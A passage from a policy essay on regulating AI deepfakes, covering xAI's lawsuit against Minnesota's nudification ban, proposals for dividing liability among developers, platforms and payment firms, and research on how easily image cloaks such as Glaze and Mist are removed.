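Much of the complaint concerns the definition of an intimate part. xAI's main example, according to News From The States, is an AI-made picture that President Trump posted of himself, cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. The picture shows men's bare chests, which xAI argues count as "breasts" under the law. xAI also objects that the law has no exception for consent or for images with political, medical or artistic value. A company that prohibits nudification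 and tries to prevent it can still owe the full penalty when a user gets past its checks.

In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) dislikes nudifiers but thinks xAI is right about this law. He compares it with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow. The earlier law covered only people who intentionally shared an image without consent, when they knew or should have known that the subject expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, research and matters of public interest. The nudification law has none of these limits. Masnick adds that the nudification law isn't about child abuse images, which are already illegal, though Hanson defended it as protection for children.

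The Attorney General's memorandum defending the state also wrongly cites the 2020 decision as authority that nonconsensual sexual images have no constitutional protection. In a passage Masnick quotes, the court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech. It upheld the law under strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means of achieving it.

Minnesota prefers the easier test, intermediate scrutiny, which lets a law burden some speech but not substantially more than necessary. Courts apply it to laws that don't depend on what the speech conveys. The state argues that its law regulates what a tool can do, much like a ban on selling lock picks, and that Grok's image generator isn't speech. xAI relies partly on a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The state replies that the newspapers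 were speaking for themselves, while xAI supplies a tool for other people's speech.

Minnesota reasonably argues that providing software isn't always speech. Its claim that the law ignores content is weaker, because whether an edit is legal depends on what the finished picture shows. Courts have sometimes treated restrictions on nude dancing as content-neutral because they targeted side effects such as crime near the clubs. But Minnesota argues that a nudified image violates the person's dignity as soon as it is created, which places the harm in the image itself.

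In its memorandum, the state also answers xAI's examples. It argues that a realistic fake differs from parody because nobody would take a parody for fact. That doesn't fully answer the bare-chest example, since a joke about a politician can include a chest that looks real. The state suggests making that picture in Photoshop instead, though a satirist with no editing skills might reasonably object. It also says adults who want nude pictures of themselves can take real ones. The state even accepts that the law would apply if AI put a fully clothed person into a Speedo, because that person never chose to appear that way.

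Minnesota is more persuasive on why punishing users isn't enough. It compares laws against sharing to putting out buckets in a flooding room without stopping the leak. A victim can't use those laws until she finds the image, and she often doesn't know whom to accuse. To strike down the whole law, xAI also has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its lawful ones. xAI offers examples but no estimate of how often people make protected images that the law would block. The state relies on an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, but doesn't show how many of them the law would cover.

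### Where the case stands

On July 31 and again on September 4, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification ban. In the later ruling, he found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also held that xAI had waited too long to sue if it truly feared irreparable harm. He didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He then refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

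On October 2 the federal appeals court in St. Louis granted xAI's request to put the law on hold until it decides the appeal. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider a company's chance of winning before they suspend a law, so the judges probably took xAI's argument seriously. Neither court has explained whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

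### What a narrower law would fix

Minnesota could meet several of these objections by rewriting the law, though each change has a price.

| Objection | Possible change | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers men's chests and swimwear | Cover only exposed genitals, buttocks and women's breasts | Apps could make humiliating fakes in underwear |
| Adults can't edit their own pictures | Exempt images whose subject consents | The operator has to check consent |
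| Careful companies still pay | Penalize only those that knew of the misuse or failed to take reasonable care | Courts have to decide what care is reasonable |
| The law has no exception for news, medicine or art | Copy the exemptions in the earlier law | Software can't reliably judge a user's purpose |

With all four changes, the law would be much more like the one that survived in 2020. It would still depend on the content of pictures, so a court might apply strict scrutiny and ask why prosecuting offenders isn't enough. Minnesota could answer with evidence about anonymous offenders and about victims who never find the image. The changes would reduce but not remove the incentive to block lawful pictures, because a company could never be sure what a court would consider reasonable care.

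A legislature could also limit the ban to services that someone designs or advertises for nudification. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Grokster*, a 2005 copyright case that Minnesota cites. It held that a company that distributes a product in order to promote infringement is liable when its users infringe. Some operators advertise their nudifiers with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", so they plainly intend the harm. Someone who believes in punishing only wrongdoers can consistently support this ban, because these operators are wrongdoers too.

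But this version would not cover the free photo editor that the classmate used, which nobody designed or advertised for nudification. If the girl can't prove who made the fake, or the boy has no money, she would have a legal claim but nobody to collect from. Supporters of wrongdoer-only liability have to either accept that result to keep general tools free of liability or support at least some duty on the editor's operator.

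## The case for dividing the duty along the supply chain

If the photo editor's operator owes the girl a duty, other companies that helped may owe her one too. The operator rents computers from one company and distributes its app through another, and a platform carried the picture to her classmates. People who would divide the duty argue that none of these companies can prevent generative misuse alone, because each controls only one step.

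In June 2024, as Lui and Miglionico recount in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, scammers took $50,000 in cryptocurrency in two hours with a fake video of Elon Musk. They renamed popular YouTube channels to look like Tesla's, streamed the video there and displayed a QR code that moved viewers to their phones, where there were fewer checks for scams. They spread the money over several digital wallets. YouTube might have noticed the renamed channels, and the developer of the video tool might have refused to copy Musk's face, but neither could stop the payments. The engineering company Arup lost $25 million because staff in Hong Kong believed a fake video conference was real. No social network carried that fake, so a duty on platforms alone would not have prevented the loss.

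### Three ways to divide it

In February 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed an open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. It called for criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly makes or helps spread harmful deepfakes, and for liability for developers and distributors whose safeguards are too easy to get around. *Combatting deepfakes*, the policy paper from the same year, makes similar demands and assigns a duty to each link in the chain. Lui and Miglionico, two law scholars in Britain, deal only with financial scams. *Targeted and Ignored*, a brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) for the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, covers sexual deepfakes of politicians and focuses on companies that neither build models nor run social networks.

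| Proposal | Who is bound | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Combatting deepfakes* | Model developers, companies that offer models or computing power, and users | Build safeguards that are hard to remove; verify accounts and cut off offenders; users must not make or spread deepfakes | Negligence liability for companies; prosecution and damages for users |
| Lui and Miglionico | Scammers, software developers and social platforms | Obtain a license; check consent before copying a face or voice; check that investment advertisers are authorized | A share of the victim's loss |
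| Shultz and colleagues | App stores, payment firms, web hosts, domain registrars and search engines | Check whom they serve; remove seized sites from search results | "Failure to prevent" liability for suppliers |

*Combatting deepfakes* borrows from rules in other industries. Makers of GPS chips must ensure that the chips stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can use them in weapons. Banks must identify their customers and watch for money laundering, and the paper would require much the same of companies that rent out computing power. Its example is Civitai, an image-model sharing site that ran on Amazon's computers. A supplier withdrew computing power after outside researchers linked the site to child sexual abuse material, but no law had required Amazon to look for misuse.

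Under the paper's plan, companies would offer models only through online services, so that they could withdraw a user's access. This would largely end the release of open-weight image models, which many people use lawfully. The paper's replies to critics don't address this major drawback.

The proposals also leave different gaps. In January 2024, more than 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, promoted an investment scam. The Facebook ads cost over $15,000 and may have reached 400,000 people. *Combatting deepfakes* would require the model's provider to cut off the group responsible, which had been caught in a similar scam months earlier. It adds no duty for Facebook, which sold the ads. Lui and Miglionico would make Facebook check whether a financial regulator had authorized the advertiser. But they don't analyze Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp, and a scammer abroad is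 unlikely to choose software whose developer has applied for a license.

Shultz and colleagues point out that EU law places its strongest duties on the largest platforms, but most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often outside the EU. They want regulators to act without waiting for a victim to complain. They would also extend the EU's nudifier ban to "gateway" sites, which display a politician's portrait and biography next to a link to a nudifier.

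### Companies that neither build models nor host posts

A nudifier needs the same commercial services as any other online business. Each supplier can make it harder to run, though the operator can usually respond.

| Supplier | What it provides | What it could do | How the operator might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Access to phone users | Test apps and remove nudifiers | Run the service as a website |
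| Payment firm | Card payments | Identify merchants and stop serving offenders | Accept cryptocurrency |
| Web host | Computers that run the site | Close the account | Move to a host in another country |
| Domain registrar | The site's web address | Suspend the address | Register another |
| Search engine | Visitors | Remove links to the site | Advertise in chat groups |

These responses lose the operator customers. A teenager who could have paid by card in an app store may not bother to buy cryptocurrency. Action against web addresses can also work quickly. *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, an earlier Agora brief (Shultz 2026), reports that the exposure of 19 European members of parliament ended when the Manhattan District Attorney seized eight domains. But Google still listed pages from another seized domain more than a month later, so Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove such results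 automatically.

California has given suppliers a precise duty. Under Assembly Bill 621, in force since January 1, 2026, the person shown in a fake or a public prosecutor can send a supplier evidence that it is helping keep a deepfake pornography service running. If the supplier doesn't take all necessary steps to stop helping within 30 days, the law presumes that it helped knowingly or recklessly, according to the bill text in LegiScan's *CA AB621*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version lists penalties of $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the supplier acted with malice. Section 230 still applies, as PolicyRisk points out, so a web host could try to use it as a defense.

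Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* gives courts a broader power that is harder to use. They can order app stores and internet providers to restrict access to a site, and payment firms and search engines to stop supporting it. Ofcom (2026), the regulator that applies for these orders, explains that it needs continuing violations of the act, not just an unpaid fine, and that it can't shut down a site worldwide. A victim can start the California deadline herself, without a court order.

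Suppliers may also cut off lawful businesses to protect themselves. In 2025 the online game shop Itch.io hid thousands of adult games, many of them lawful, from its search pages after pressure from payment companies. A payment firm earns very little from any one small merchant, so it has little reason to investigate before refusing service. California's rule limits this danger because the duty begins only when someone supplies evidence about a particular service.

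### The "failure to prevent" model

A law against supplying harmful tools can fail if prosecutors must prove what the supplier intended. *Combatting deepfakes* discusses a 2023 British bill that would have covered people who made equipment intending to help others create intimate images. An operator could avoid liability by claiming that he meant his tool for consensual edits, even if most of his users edited images without consent.

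Britain has made it an offense for companies to fail to prevent bribery, then tax evasion and, since September 1, 2025, fraud. These "failure to prevent" offenses don't require proof of the company's intent. According to the Home Office's official guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), a large organization is guilty of the fraud offense if an employee, agent or other "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit it or, in some cases, its clients. Prosecutors don't have to show that any manager knew. The organization has a defense if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was unreasonable to expect any. Otherwise, it can face an unlimited fine. "Large" means meeting at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets.

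The company has to prove its defense on the balance of probabilities. This would help with a problem that Lui and Miglionico concede, which is that their own scheme requires the victim to prove which decision in the supply chain led to the harm. A platform has records of its internal checks, which a scam victim knows nothing about. The defense also addresses xAI's complaint about Minnesota's law, under which a careful company can owe the full penalty. According to the Fraud Advisory Panel's *Failure to prevent fraud offence*, the official guidance uses the same six principles as the guidance on bribery and tax evasion, so large companies already know what "reasonable procedures" involve.

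But the existing offense would not cover most suppliers of a nudifier. If a payment firm processes a nudifier's sales, the operator is the firm's customer and does nothing on its behalf, so he isn't an associated person. He also acts for his own benefit, and making a sexual deepfake is not in itself fraud. A scam advertiser is likewise only a customer of the platform. To adopt the recommendation of Shultz and colleagues, the EU would have to make companies answer for their customers' crimes, a much larger responsibility than answering for their own staff. It would also need a different size limit, because the British one would exempt a small web host that served only nudifiers.

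### What a second layer adds

Adding a layer of protection can cost more than the harm it prevents, though supporters of a divided duty often assume that more layers are better. In the opening section's invented example, when no offender switches tools, developer safeguards prevent 60% of $10 million in yearly harm for $1 million, a net benefit of $5 million. Platform measures catch 30% of the remaining harm for another $2 million. Together they prevent 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72% of the harm, but the net benefit falls to $4.2 million.

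If 80% of the offenders who meet a refusal switch tools, the safeguards prevent only 12% of the harm. Safeguards and platform measures together then prevent 1 − 0.88 × 0.7 = 38.4% and net $0.84 million, against $1 million for platform measures alone. So dividing the duty loses in both cases. In the first, the safeguards leave too little harm for platform measures to justify their cost, and in the second, the safeguards prevent too little harm to justify their own. Dividing the duty can win when the safeguards' effectiveness falls between these two cases.

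| Offenders who switch tools | Safeguards alone | Platform measures alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5m | $1m | $4.2m |
| 60% | $1.4m | $1m | $1.68m |
| 80% | $0.2m | $1m | $0.84m |

With these figures, the pair does better than either measure alone if between about 44% and 76% of offenders switch. In general, another layer is worth adding if

*s* × *R* > *c*

where *R* is the yearly harm that the existing layers leave, *s* is the share of it that the new layer would prevent, and *c* is the new layer's yearly cost.

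Duties on suppliers could matter more than this formula first suggests, because they can make the other layers work better. Suppose app stores and payment firms spend $0.5 million a year removing nudifiers, and this cuts switching from 80% to 50%. The safeguards then prevent 30% of the harm instead of 12%. All three layers together prevent 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of the harm and net $1.6 million. That is more than platform measures net alone, even though adding only the safeguards to those measures would have cost more than it saved.

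The calculation assumes that a fake that gets past one layer is no more likely than other fakes to get past the next. That may be too optimistic. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home to avoid refusals may also share the result in an encrypted chat to avoid the platform's software. The layers would then mostly catch the same careless offenders, and the second would add less than the table shows.

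### When each company blames the next

Dividing a duty lets every company blame someone else. The photo editor's operator can argue that the platform should have caught the picture, the platform can argue that the operator should never have made it, and both can blame the classmate. Lui and Miglionico acknowledge that their scheme risks "diluting accountability". Lang and Saghafi (2026) explain in *Assembly Bill 621* that companies that facilitated sexual deepfakes long escaped liability with similar excuses, claiming innocence, ignorance or lack of control.

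A legislature can answer this objection by giving each company a task that it must perform whatever the others do. The editor's operator has to block edits that add nudity to a real person's photo. The platform has to check who its advertisers are and match uploads against reported pictures. The payment firm has to stop serving a nudifier within 30 days of receiving evidence. If it misses the deadline, it can't excuse itself by pointing to the operator's worse conduct or by claiming ignorance, because it has already received the evidence. Assigning tasks also reduces the problem economists identified, described earlier, in which two parties each spend too little because neither knows whom a court will hold liable.

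But a company can perform a specific task without achieving anything. EU law requires large platforms to disclose who paid for an ad, but in a blog post also called *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz describes thousands of Facebook ads for nudifiers that listed fictitious or unverifiable names. He wants platforms to accept ads only from verified businesses, and app stores to stop relying on face-swapping apps' own descriptions of their purpose. The law therefore has to require companies to verify the information they collect.

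A fixed list of tasks will also miss methods of misuse that nobody foresaw. Lawmakers can add a general duty to take reasonable care, but companies will then argue again about which of them should have acted. A sensible compromise is to assign specific tasks for known problems, such as unchecked advertisers, and keep the general duty for the rest.

### Dividing the loss from one scam

Sometimes several companies will fail at their tasks in the same case, and a court will have to divide the victim's loss. Lui and Miglionico would do this case by case, according to what each party contributed, but they give no formula. They mention a NatWest customer in Britain who lost £150,000 to a scam with a fake video of the consumer-finance expert Martin Lewis. Suppose that the scammer made the video with a commercial tool that didn't check consent, and that a social network sold him an ad without checking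 whether he was authorized to offer investments. A court could proceed as follows:

1. It identifies the task that each company failed to perform.
2. It estimates the chance that performing the task would have prevented the loss. Checking the advertiser might have had a 60% chance. A consent check might have had only a 20% chance, because the scammer could have used another tool.
3. It sets the scammer's share, say 60%, because he intended the harm.
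4. It divides the remaining 40% between the companies in the ratio of those chances, 3 to 1. The network's share is 30% and the developer's is 10%.

The scammer owes £90,000, the network £45,000 and the developer £15,000. If each pays only its own share and nobody finds the scammer, the customer recovers £60,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer could collect the full £150,000 from the network, which could then try to recover the others' shares. A third possibility is to divide the scammer's share between the two companies in the 3-to-1 ratio of their own shares, so the network pays £112,500 and the developer £37,500.

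Lui and Miglionico want the parties to bear losses "proportionately", but they also cite the EU's new product liability directive, which makes several companies jointly and severally liable. The directive wouldn't help this customer, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. The choice between the two rules matters a great deal because scammers are hard to find. Proportionate shares leave most of the loss with the victim and give the network too little reason to check advertisers. Joint and several liability protects the victim, but a small developer responsible for a tenth of the loss might have to pay all of it if the network were insolvent or out of reach. A third option, dividing the scammer's share between the companies, seems the fairest as long as both can pay.

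Estimating these percentages in every case would be slow and expensive. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar has proposed basing a party's share partly on a "safety score", so that a party with a safer general record pays a smaller fraction. Lui and Miglionico think this could work for software developers but doubt that anyone could collect the data needed to score anonymous scammers.

For certain phishing scams, in which criminals trick people into giving away their account details, Singapore assigns the loss in a fixed order instead of splitting it by percentage. Since December 2024, its Shared Responsibility Framework has given banks and phone companies specific duties. A bank that fails in its duties bears the loss. If the bank meets its duties but the phone company doesn't, the phone company pays. If both meet their duties, the customer bears the loss. The fixed order leaves little room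 for blame-shifting, but the framework doesn't cover victims who authorize the payment themselves, as people usually do when a fake celebrity persuades them to invest.

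## Does cloaking work, and do people use it?

Under Singapore's rule, the customer bears the loss once the bank and the phone company have met their duties. A similar rule for fakes would be fair only if people had a dependable way to protect their own pictures, and cloaking is the main candidate. In tests by the cloaks' makers, cloaks clearly disrupted the models they were designed for. Outside researchers have since run a harder test, checking whether a cloak still works after someone processes the picture. Processing that stops a cloak from working is called purification, and it has become easy to do.

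### Removal by ordinary image models

Until recently, purification usually required software built to defeat one kind of protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, tested whether general-purpose models that redraw a picture on request could purify images instead. They used four open-weight models and a commercial one from OpenAI, and in the main tests they didn't adapt any of the models to the protection being attacked.

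Only two of the six schemes attacked are cloaks. UnGANable protects pictures of faces against an older type of image generator, and Mist protects artworks against style imitation, as Glaze does. The other four hide a mark in a picture that lets someone identify or trace the picture later.

| Scheme | Purpose | What the team measured | Protected | After redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Stop changes to a face | Rebuilt faces that match the original | 0% | 78% |
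| Mist | Stop style imitation | Imitations for which Van Gogh is among software's top three guesses | 1% | 75% |
| SIREN | Show that someone tuned a model on the picture | Generated images traced to marked ones | 100% | 2% |
| PRC | Watermark AI-made pictures | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring | Watermark AI-made pictures | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE | Watermark existing pictures | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |

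VINE held up best, but a much slighter edit then cut its detection rate to 7%.

The generator that UnGANable targets has to rebuild a face from an internal description before altering it, and the cloak spoils that description. The team started with 500 computer-generated faces and dropped those the cloak had failed to protect, so none of the remaining faces could be rebuilt correctly at first. After an ordinary model redrew them, 78% could be. Simple smoothing alone made 63% of them rebuildable, so this cloak was already fragile.

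The evidence on Mist is more mixed. The team tuned a model on 19 cloaked Van Gogh pictures, before and after redrawing. Redrawing raised the share of imitations with Van Gogh among the software's top three guesses from 1% to 75%, but he was the first guess for only 4%. In a second test, 15 people compared generated pictures of cats. In more than 80% of pairs, they found results from pictures redrawn by the commercial model more fitting than results from never-cloaked pictures. But they did not significantly prefer results from never-cloaked pictures to results from pictures still cloaked with Mist, so it is unclear how much protection there was to remove.

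Redrawing works because these models have learned what ordinary pictures look like from huge collections of them. They keep the face or the brushwork and tend to drop faint patterns that ordinary pictures don't contain. Newer and larger models generally removed more of these patterns, and the commercial model in the study dates from 2025. Pleimling and colleagues tried to make UnGANable's cloak resistant for 17 faces by including the redrawing step in its calculation, but 83% of the new cloaks still failed.

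This weakens the argument that cloaking deters casual offenders. PhotoGuard was meant to make faking a picture take real effort again, but redrawing the picture first adds perhaps a few minutes. The classmate from the earlier example would still have to realize that the girl's photo was cloaked, and if he was acting on a whim, he might blame the app and give up. But the operator of a nudifier app could add the redrawing step once for all customers, who would never need to know about it.

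### Glaze after an ordinary upload

A cloak can also fail without an attacker, because social networks compress and shrink the pictures people upload. In *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, Nasyrov, Bach and Laube (2025) tested how such changes affect Glaze 2.1. They cloaked 20 pictures by each of four historical artists (Van Gogh, Dürer, Rousseau and Mucha) at the strongest setting. For each artist they tuned five models: one on the originals, one on the cloaked pictures and three on cloaked pictures altered in different ways. Ninety people, recruited without regard to art expertise, then chose the generated pictures that best represented each artist's style.

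| Pictures used for tuning | Generated pictures that raters chose | Share of Glaze's effect lost |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 57.4% | – |
| Cloaked | 26.5% | 0% |
| Cloaked, then blurred and sharpened | 38.2% | 38% |
| Cloaked, then shrunk | 42.8% | 53% |
| Cloaked, then compressed | 45.5% | 61% |

The last column compares each result with the gap of 30.9 percentage points between the originals and the cloaked pictures. Glaze more than halved the raters' choices when the pictures were not altered afterwards. Compression at the level the team had measured on Instagram undid about three-fifths of that effect. An imitator would not need to compress the pictures, since Instagram does so when the artist uploads them.

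When a model's output was uneven, the team generated up to 25 pictures per prompt and kept the best three. This favors the imitator, but a real imitator would do the same. The choice of artists is a bigger weakness, because image models are trained on so many Van Goghs that they can imitate him without any tuning. Raters chose Van Gogh imitations based on compressed cloaked pictures more often than those based on the originals, 68.5% against 54.4%. A loss of protection alone can't explain that difference.

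Januseva and Zarina (2025), in *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, avoided this problem by using 20 digital portraits that one of them had drawn and never published. They tuned models on cloaked and uncloaked versions, and 71 people rated how closely the results resembled the artist's work. The average rating was 58% without protection and 51% with Glaze at its default strength, even though nobody had tried to remove the cloak. Glaze's high setting lowered the average to 28%, and Mist's default setting lowered it to 17%. The test covers only one artist, but it suggests that Glaze's default does little to protect some digital illustrations, a kind of work that artists often post online.

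### Three years of attacks and updates

Researchers began publishing ways to defeat Glaze in 2023, the year it came out. The Glaze team responded to an early method, IMPRESS, by pointing out that its inventors had used automated scores instead of human judges and that it did poorly on living artists' work. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tried to address both criticisms in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They used work by ten artists, five of them living, and asked people to compare imitations of purified art with imitations of art that had never been cloaked.

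Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against four purification methods and concluded that people could easily get around all three tools. The simplest methods needed little skill and had existed before the tools did. Glaze also lost much of its effect when the team switched to another popular tuning program without trying to defeat the protection, and artists can't control which program an imitator uses. The raters who judged the imitations were online workers, partly because most of the artists the team approached didn't want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' limits. The researchers argue that lay judgments matter anyway, because ordinary buyers decide whether an imitation is good enough.

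The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues acknowledge protects against the specific attacks they described. A year later, compression removed much of that version's effect.

LightShed, a removal method from 2025, relies on cloaking tools being public. Anyone can cloak thousands of their own pictures and train software on the difference between the originals and the cloaked copies. LightShed did badly when Pleimling and colleagues tried it on Mist. Raters preferred results from never-cloaked pictures in over 85% of comparisons. Pleimling and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so this doesn't settle how well LightShed works. But the Glaze team can't block LightShed's approach by keeping its code secret, because an attacker only needs the program that artists download.

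Nasyrov and colleagues quote the Glaze team's general reply that "security is an ongoing battle" and that artists understand the need for updates. This is a good reason to keep improving the tool, but an update helps only pictures that artists haven't posted yet.

### Why the attacker has the advantage

A photo's owner has to choose a cloak before posting, but an attacker can wait for a method that defeats it. If there were a 20% chance each year that someone released such a method, a photo that a girl cloaked today at 16 would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of still being protected when she was 21, and an 11% chance when she was 26.

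An attacker can also try several methods on the same picture and keep the best result. If each of five methods works on 30% of pictures, and they fail independently, at least one works on 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. A cloak's average performance against purification is therefore misleading, because the cloak must withstand every method the attacker tries.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, offer an explanation of why cloaks are so easy to remove. They treat purification as a search for the most natural-looking picture among all those very close to the cloaked one. If the cloak has made the picture less natural, the original is a better candidate and the search can recover it. A cloak can resist a perfect search only if the cloaked picture is at least as natural as the original. Making the cloak invisible to people isn't enough, because software can detect changes that people can't see.

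Earlier cloaks mostly fail this test because they add too much very fine detail. Any picture can be separated into bands, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine grain, and in natural pictures the strength of each band falls steeply as the detail gets finer. BlurGuard measures how far a cloak disturbs this pattern:

largest value, over all bands *b*, of |log(*P′_b* / *P_b*)|

*P_b* is the strength of band *b* in the original, and *P′_b* is its strength in the cloaked picture. If a cloak raises the finest band from 2 to 8, the value for that band is log 4, or about 1.39. Blurring the cloak until the band's strength falls to 3 reduces the value to 0.41. BlurGuard divides the picture into regions such as face, hair and sky, and adjusts the blur in each to keep the largest value low while still disrupting the model.

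Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard against an attacker who tries many purification methods on each picture and keeps the best result. On one standard measure, BlurGuard kept up to 93% of its effect, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. That is an improvement against the methods they tried, but an attacker can still use one that appears later. Other makers often haven't tested their cloaks this way. Of the 34 methods against existing generators that Zhang and colleagues list in their survey, 18 had faced a deliberate attempt at removal, and the researchers warn that the protection didn't necessarily survive.

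### How many artists protect their work

Artists have more reason than most people to protect their pictures, and many try. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists, two-thirds of them professionals, and found that 83% had taken some action in response to AI-made art. Of those, 71% used Glaze, or about 59% of the whole sample. The rate among artists in general is probably much lower, because the research team recruited through artists' own networks and included two of Glaze's creators. In the survey by Januseva and Zarina, only four of 45 artists used Glaze and two used Nightshade. Two-thirds did nothing to protect the work they posted, and most of the others just added a signature or a visible watermark.

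Download counts look more favorable, but they don't show how many people use cloaking regularly or how many cloaks survive being uploaded. Hönig and colleagues report that people had downloaded cloaking tools more than a million times by mid-2024. Someone who installs every new version is counted several times, and someone who gives up after one picture because the tool is slow counts as much as someone who cloaks a whole portfolio.

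Artists can also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, to stay off their websites. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 59% of artists had never heard of it. After reading a short explanation, nearly all of them understood it, and 75% said they would probably use it.

Of the 38 artists who had a website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 still hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over the file. The team also examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that most of the hosting services they used didn't let customers edit it.

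Two of those services show how much the default matters. Squarespace, which hosts about a fifth of the sites, offers a simple switch to block AI crawlers, and 17% of its artists had turned it on. Carbonmade blocks two AI crawlers by default for all its artists, but it hosts only 1.5% of the sites. The protected sites on the two services make up about 5% of the total. Among the largest websites, which have technical staff, 12% to 14% blocked at least one AI crawler.

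When Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own websites, most of those from large AI companies obeyed the file, though ByteDance's did not. But the file can't stop someone from saving a picture by hand, which is all a classmate or a style imitator needs to do.

Many artists show less of their work. UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?*, a summary of the same study, reports that 60% had cut back on what they shared online and 51% posted only low-resolution images. Both measures work without special software, but they make it harder for clients to find an artist or judge the work.

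These surveys provide little evidence about people who aren't artists. The Latvian survey included 26 of them, but only the artists received its questions about protecting work. We might expect other people to use cloaking less. An artist knows that imitators may want her portfolio, while a sixteen-year-old posting a holiday photo has no particular reason to think a classmate will misuse it.

### Time, hardware and visible damage

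Cloaking a picture on an ordinary computer can take far longer than the seven minutes that Glaze's makers reported. Januseva and Zarina, who had no powerful graphics card, needed two to three hours per picture with Glaze and an hour with Nightshade. At that speed, cloaking a portfolio of 200 pictures with Glaze would take 17 to 25 days of continuous running.

Glaze and Nightshade need a graphics card with 5 gigabytes of memory to run at a reasonable speed, and Mist needs 6. Mist's desktop program kept failing for Januseva and Zarina. They also tried a version that runs on Google's computers, which took about two and a half minutes per picture after they corrected errors in its setup files. Artists who work on paper or a tablet may not own a suitable computer. Glaze has a web version, but Januseva and Zarina found invitations to it hard to get. Cara, a social network for artists, offers its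 members built-in access to Glaze, which avoids most of these problems for pictures posted there.

Stronger cloaks are also easier to see. Januseva and Zarina asked their 71 respondents whether they would accept each tool's visible changes in return for its protection. For Mist, 79% said yes at the default strength but only 49% at the maximum, which leaves a clear repeating pattern across the picture. Glaze changed pictures the least, yet only 38% would use its default setting, usually because they thought it protected too little. Respondents were quite willing to accept some damage if the protection worked, but they were judging illustrations and might be less tolerant of patterns across their own faces.

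### False confidence

A weak cloak can leave an artist worse off if she trusts it and posts more pictures as a result. Suppose the cloak prevents 20% of the misuse of each picture. If she posts 25% more pictures, her total risk stays the same, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If she posts 50% more, her total risk is 20% higher than it was without the cloak.

Monteiro, Wu and Das (2025), in *Imago Obscura*, observed how people react to a related tool. Their tool points out private details in a photo, such as a street sign or a stranger's face, and helps the user blur or replace them rather than cloak the photo. Fifteen students and researchers each brought two photos they had already shared and two they had held back over privacy concerns. After using the tool, they rated the risk in the held-back photos an average of 2.3 points lower on a five-point scale.

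Some of that relief was justified, because the tool had helped participants deal with details that worried them. But in a separate test on a standard collection of photos, it was only about 70% accurate at identifying sensitive objects. Some participants believed it had dealt with every risk and felt more confident about sharing. Others became more worried and expected to share less. The study was small and took place in a laboratory, so it can't show what people would do over months.

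False confidence is probably a greater problem with cloaking than with blurring, because a user can see whether a blur covers a license plate but can't see whether a cloak works. To find out, she would have to try to make a fake of herself with the tools an offender might use, and even a reassuring result would apply only to the tools she tried.

### What a perfect cloak would leave exposed

Even a cloak that was instant, invisible and impossible to remove would protect only the copies that carried it. Most people already have years of uncloaked photos online or on other people's phones, and cloaking the originals now wouldn't change those copies. It also wouldn't undo what existing models have already learned from uncloaked pictures. Januseva and Zarina mention a website where artists can ask AI companies to leave their work out of training, but this applies only to future training.

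Other people also take pictures of us. Several participants in the Imago Obscura study had held back photos because friends or strangers appeared in them, and one noticed shop workers in the background only with the tool's help. Those workers had no say, so their protection depended entirely on whether the person with the camera thought of them.

A nudifier needs only one uncloaked photo. If 40 photos of the girl are online and each has a 95% chance of being cloaked, the chance that all of them are cloaked is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. In the other 87% of cases, the classmate can find at least one that isn't. Artists are in a better position because imitating a style takes many pictures and, in the makers' tests, partial cloaking worked better for art than for faces.

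Cloaking also takes the most effort for the people who are most exposed. News photographers publish uncloaked pictures of politicians and actors every day. Successful illustrators, whose styles are worth copying, have the most old work in circulation and the most new work to cloak. People who can't afford a fast computer wait the longest for each picture.

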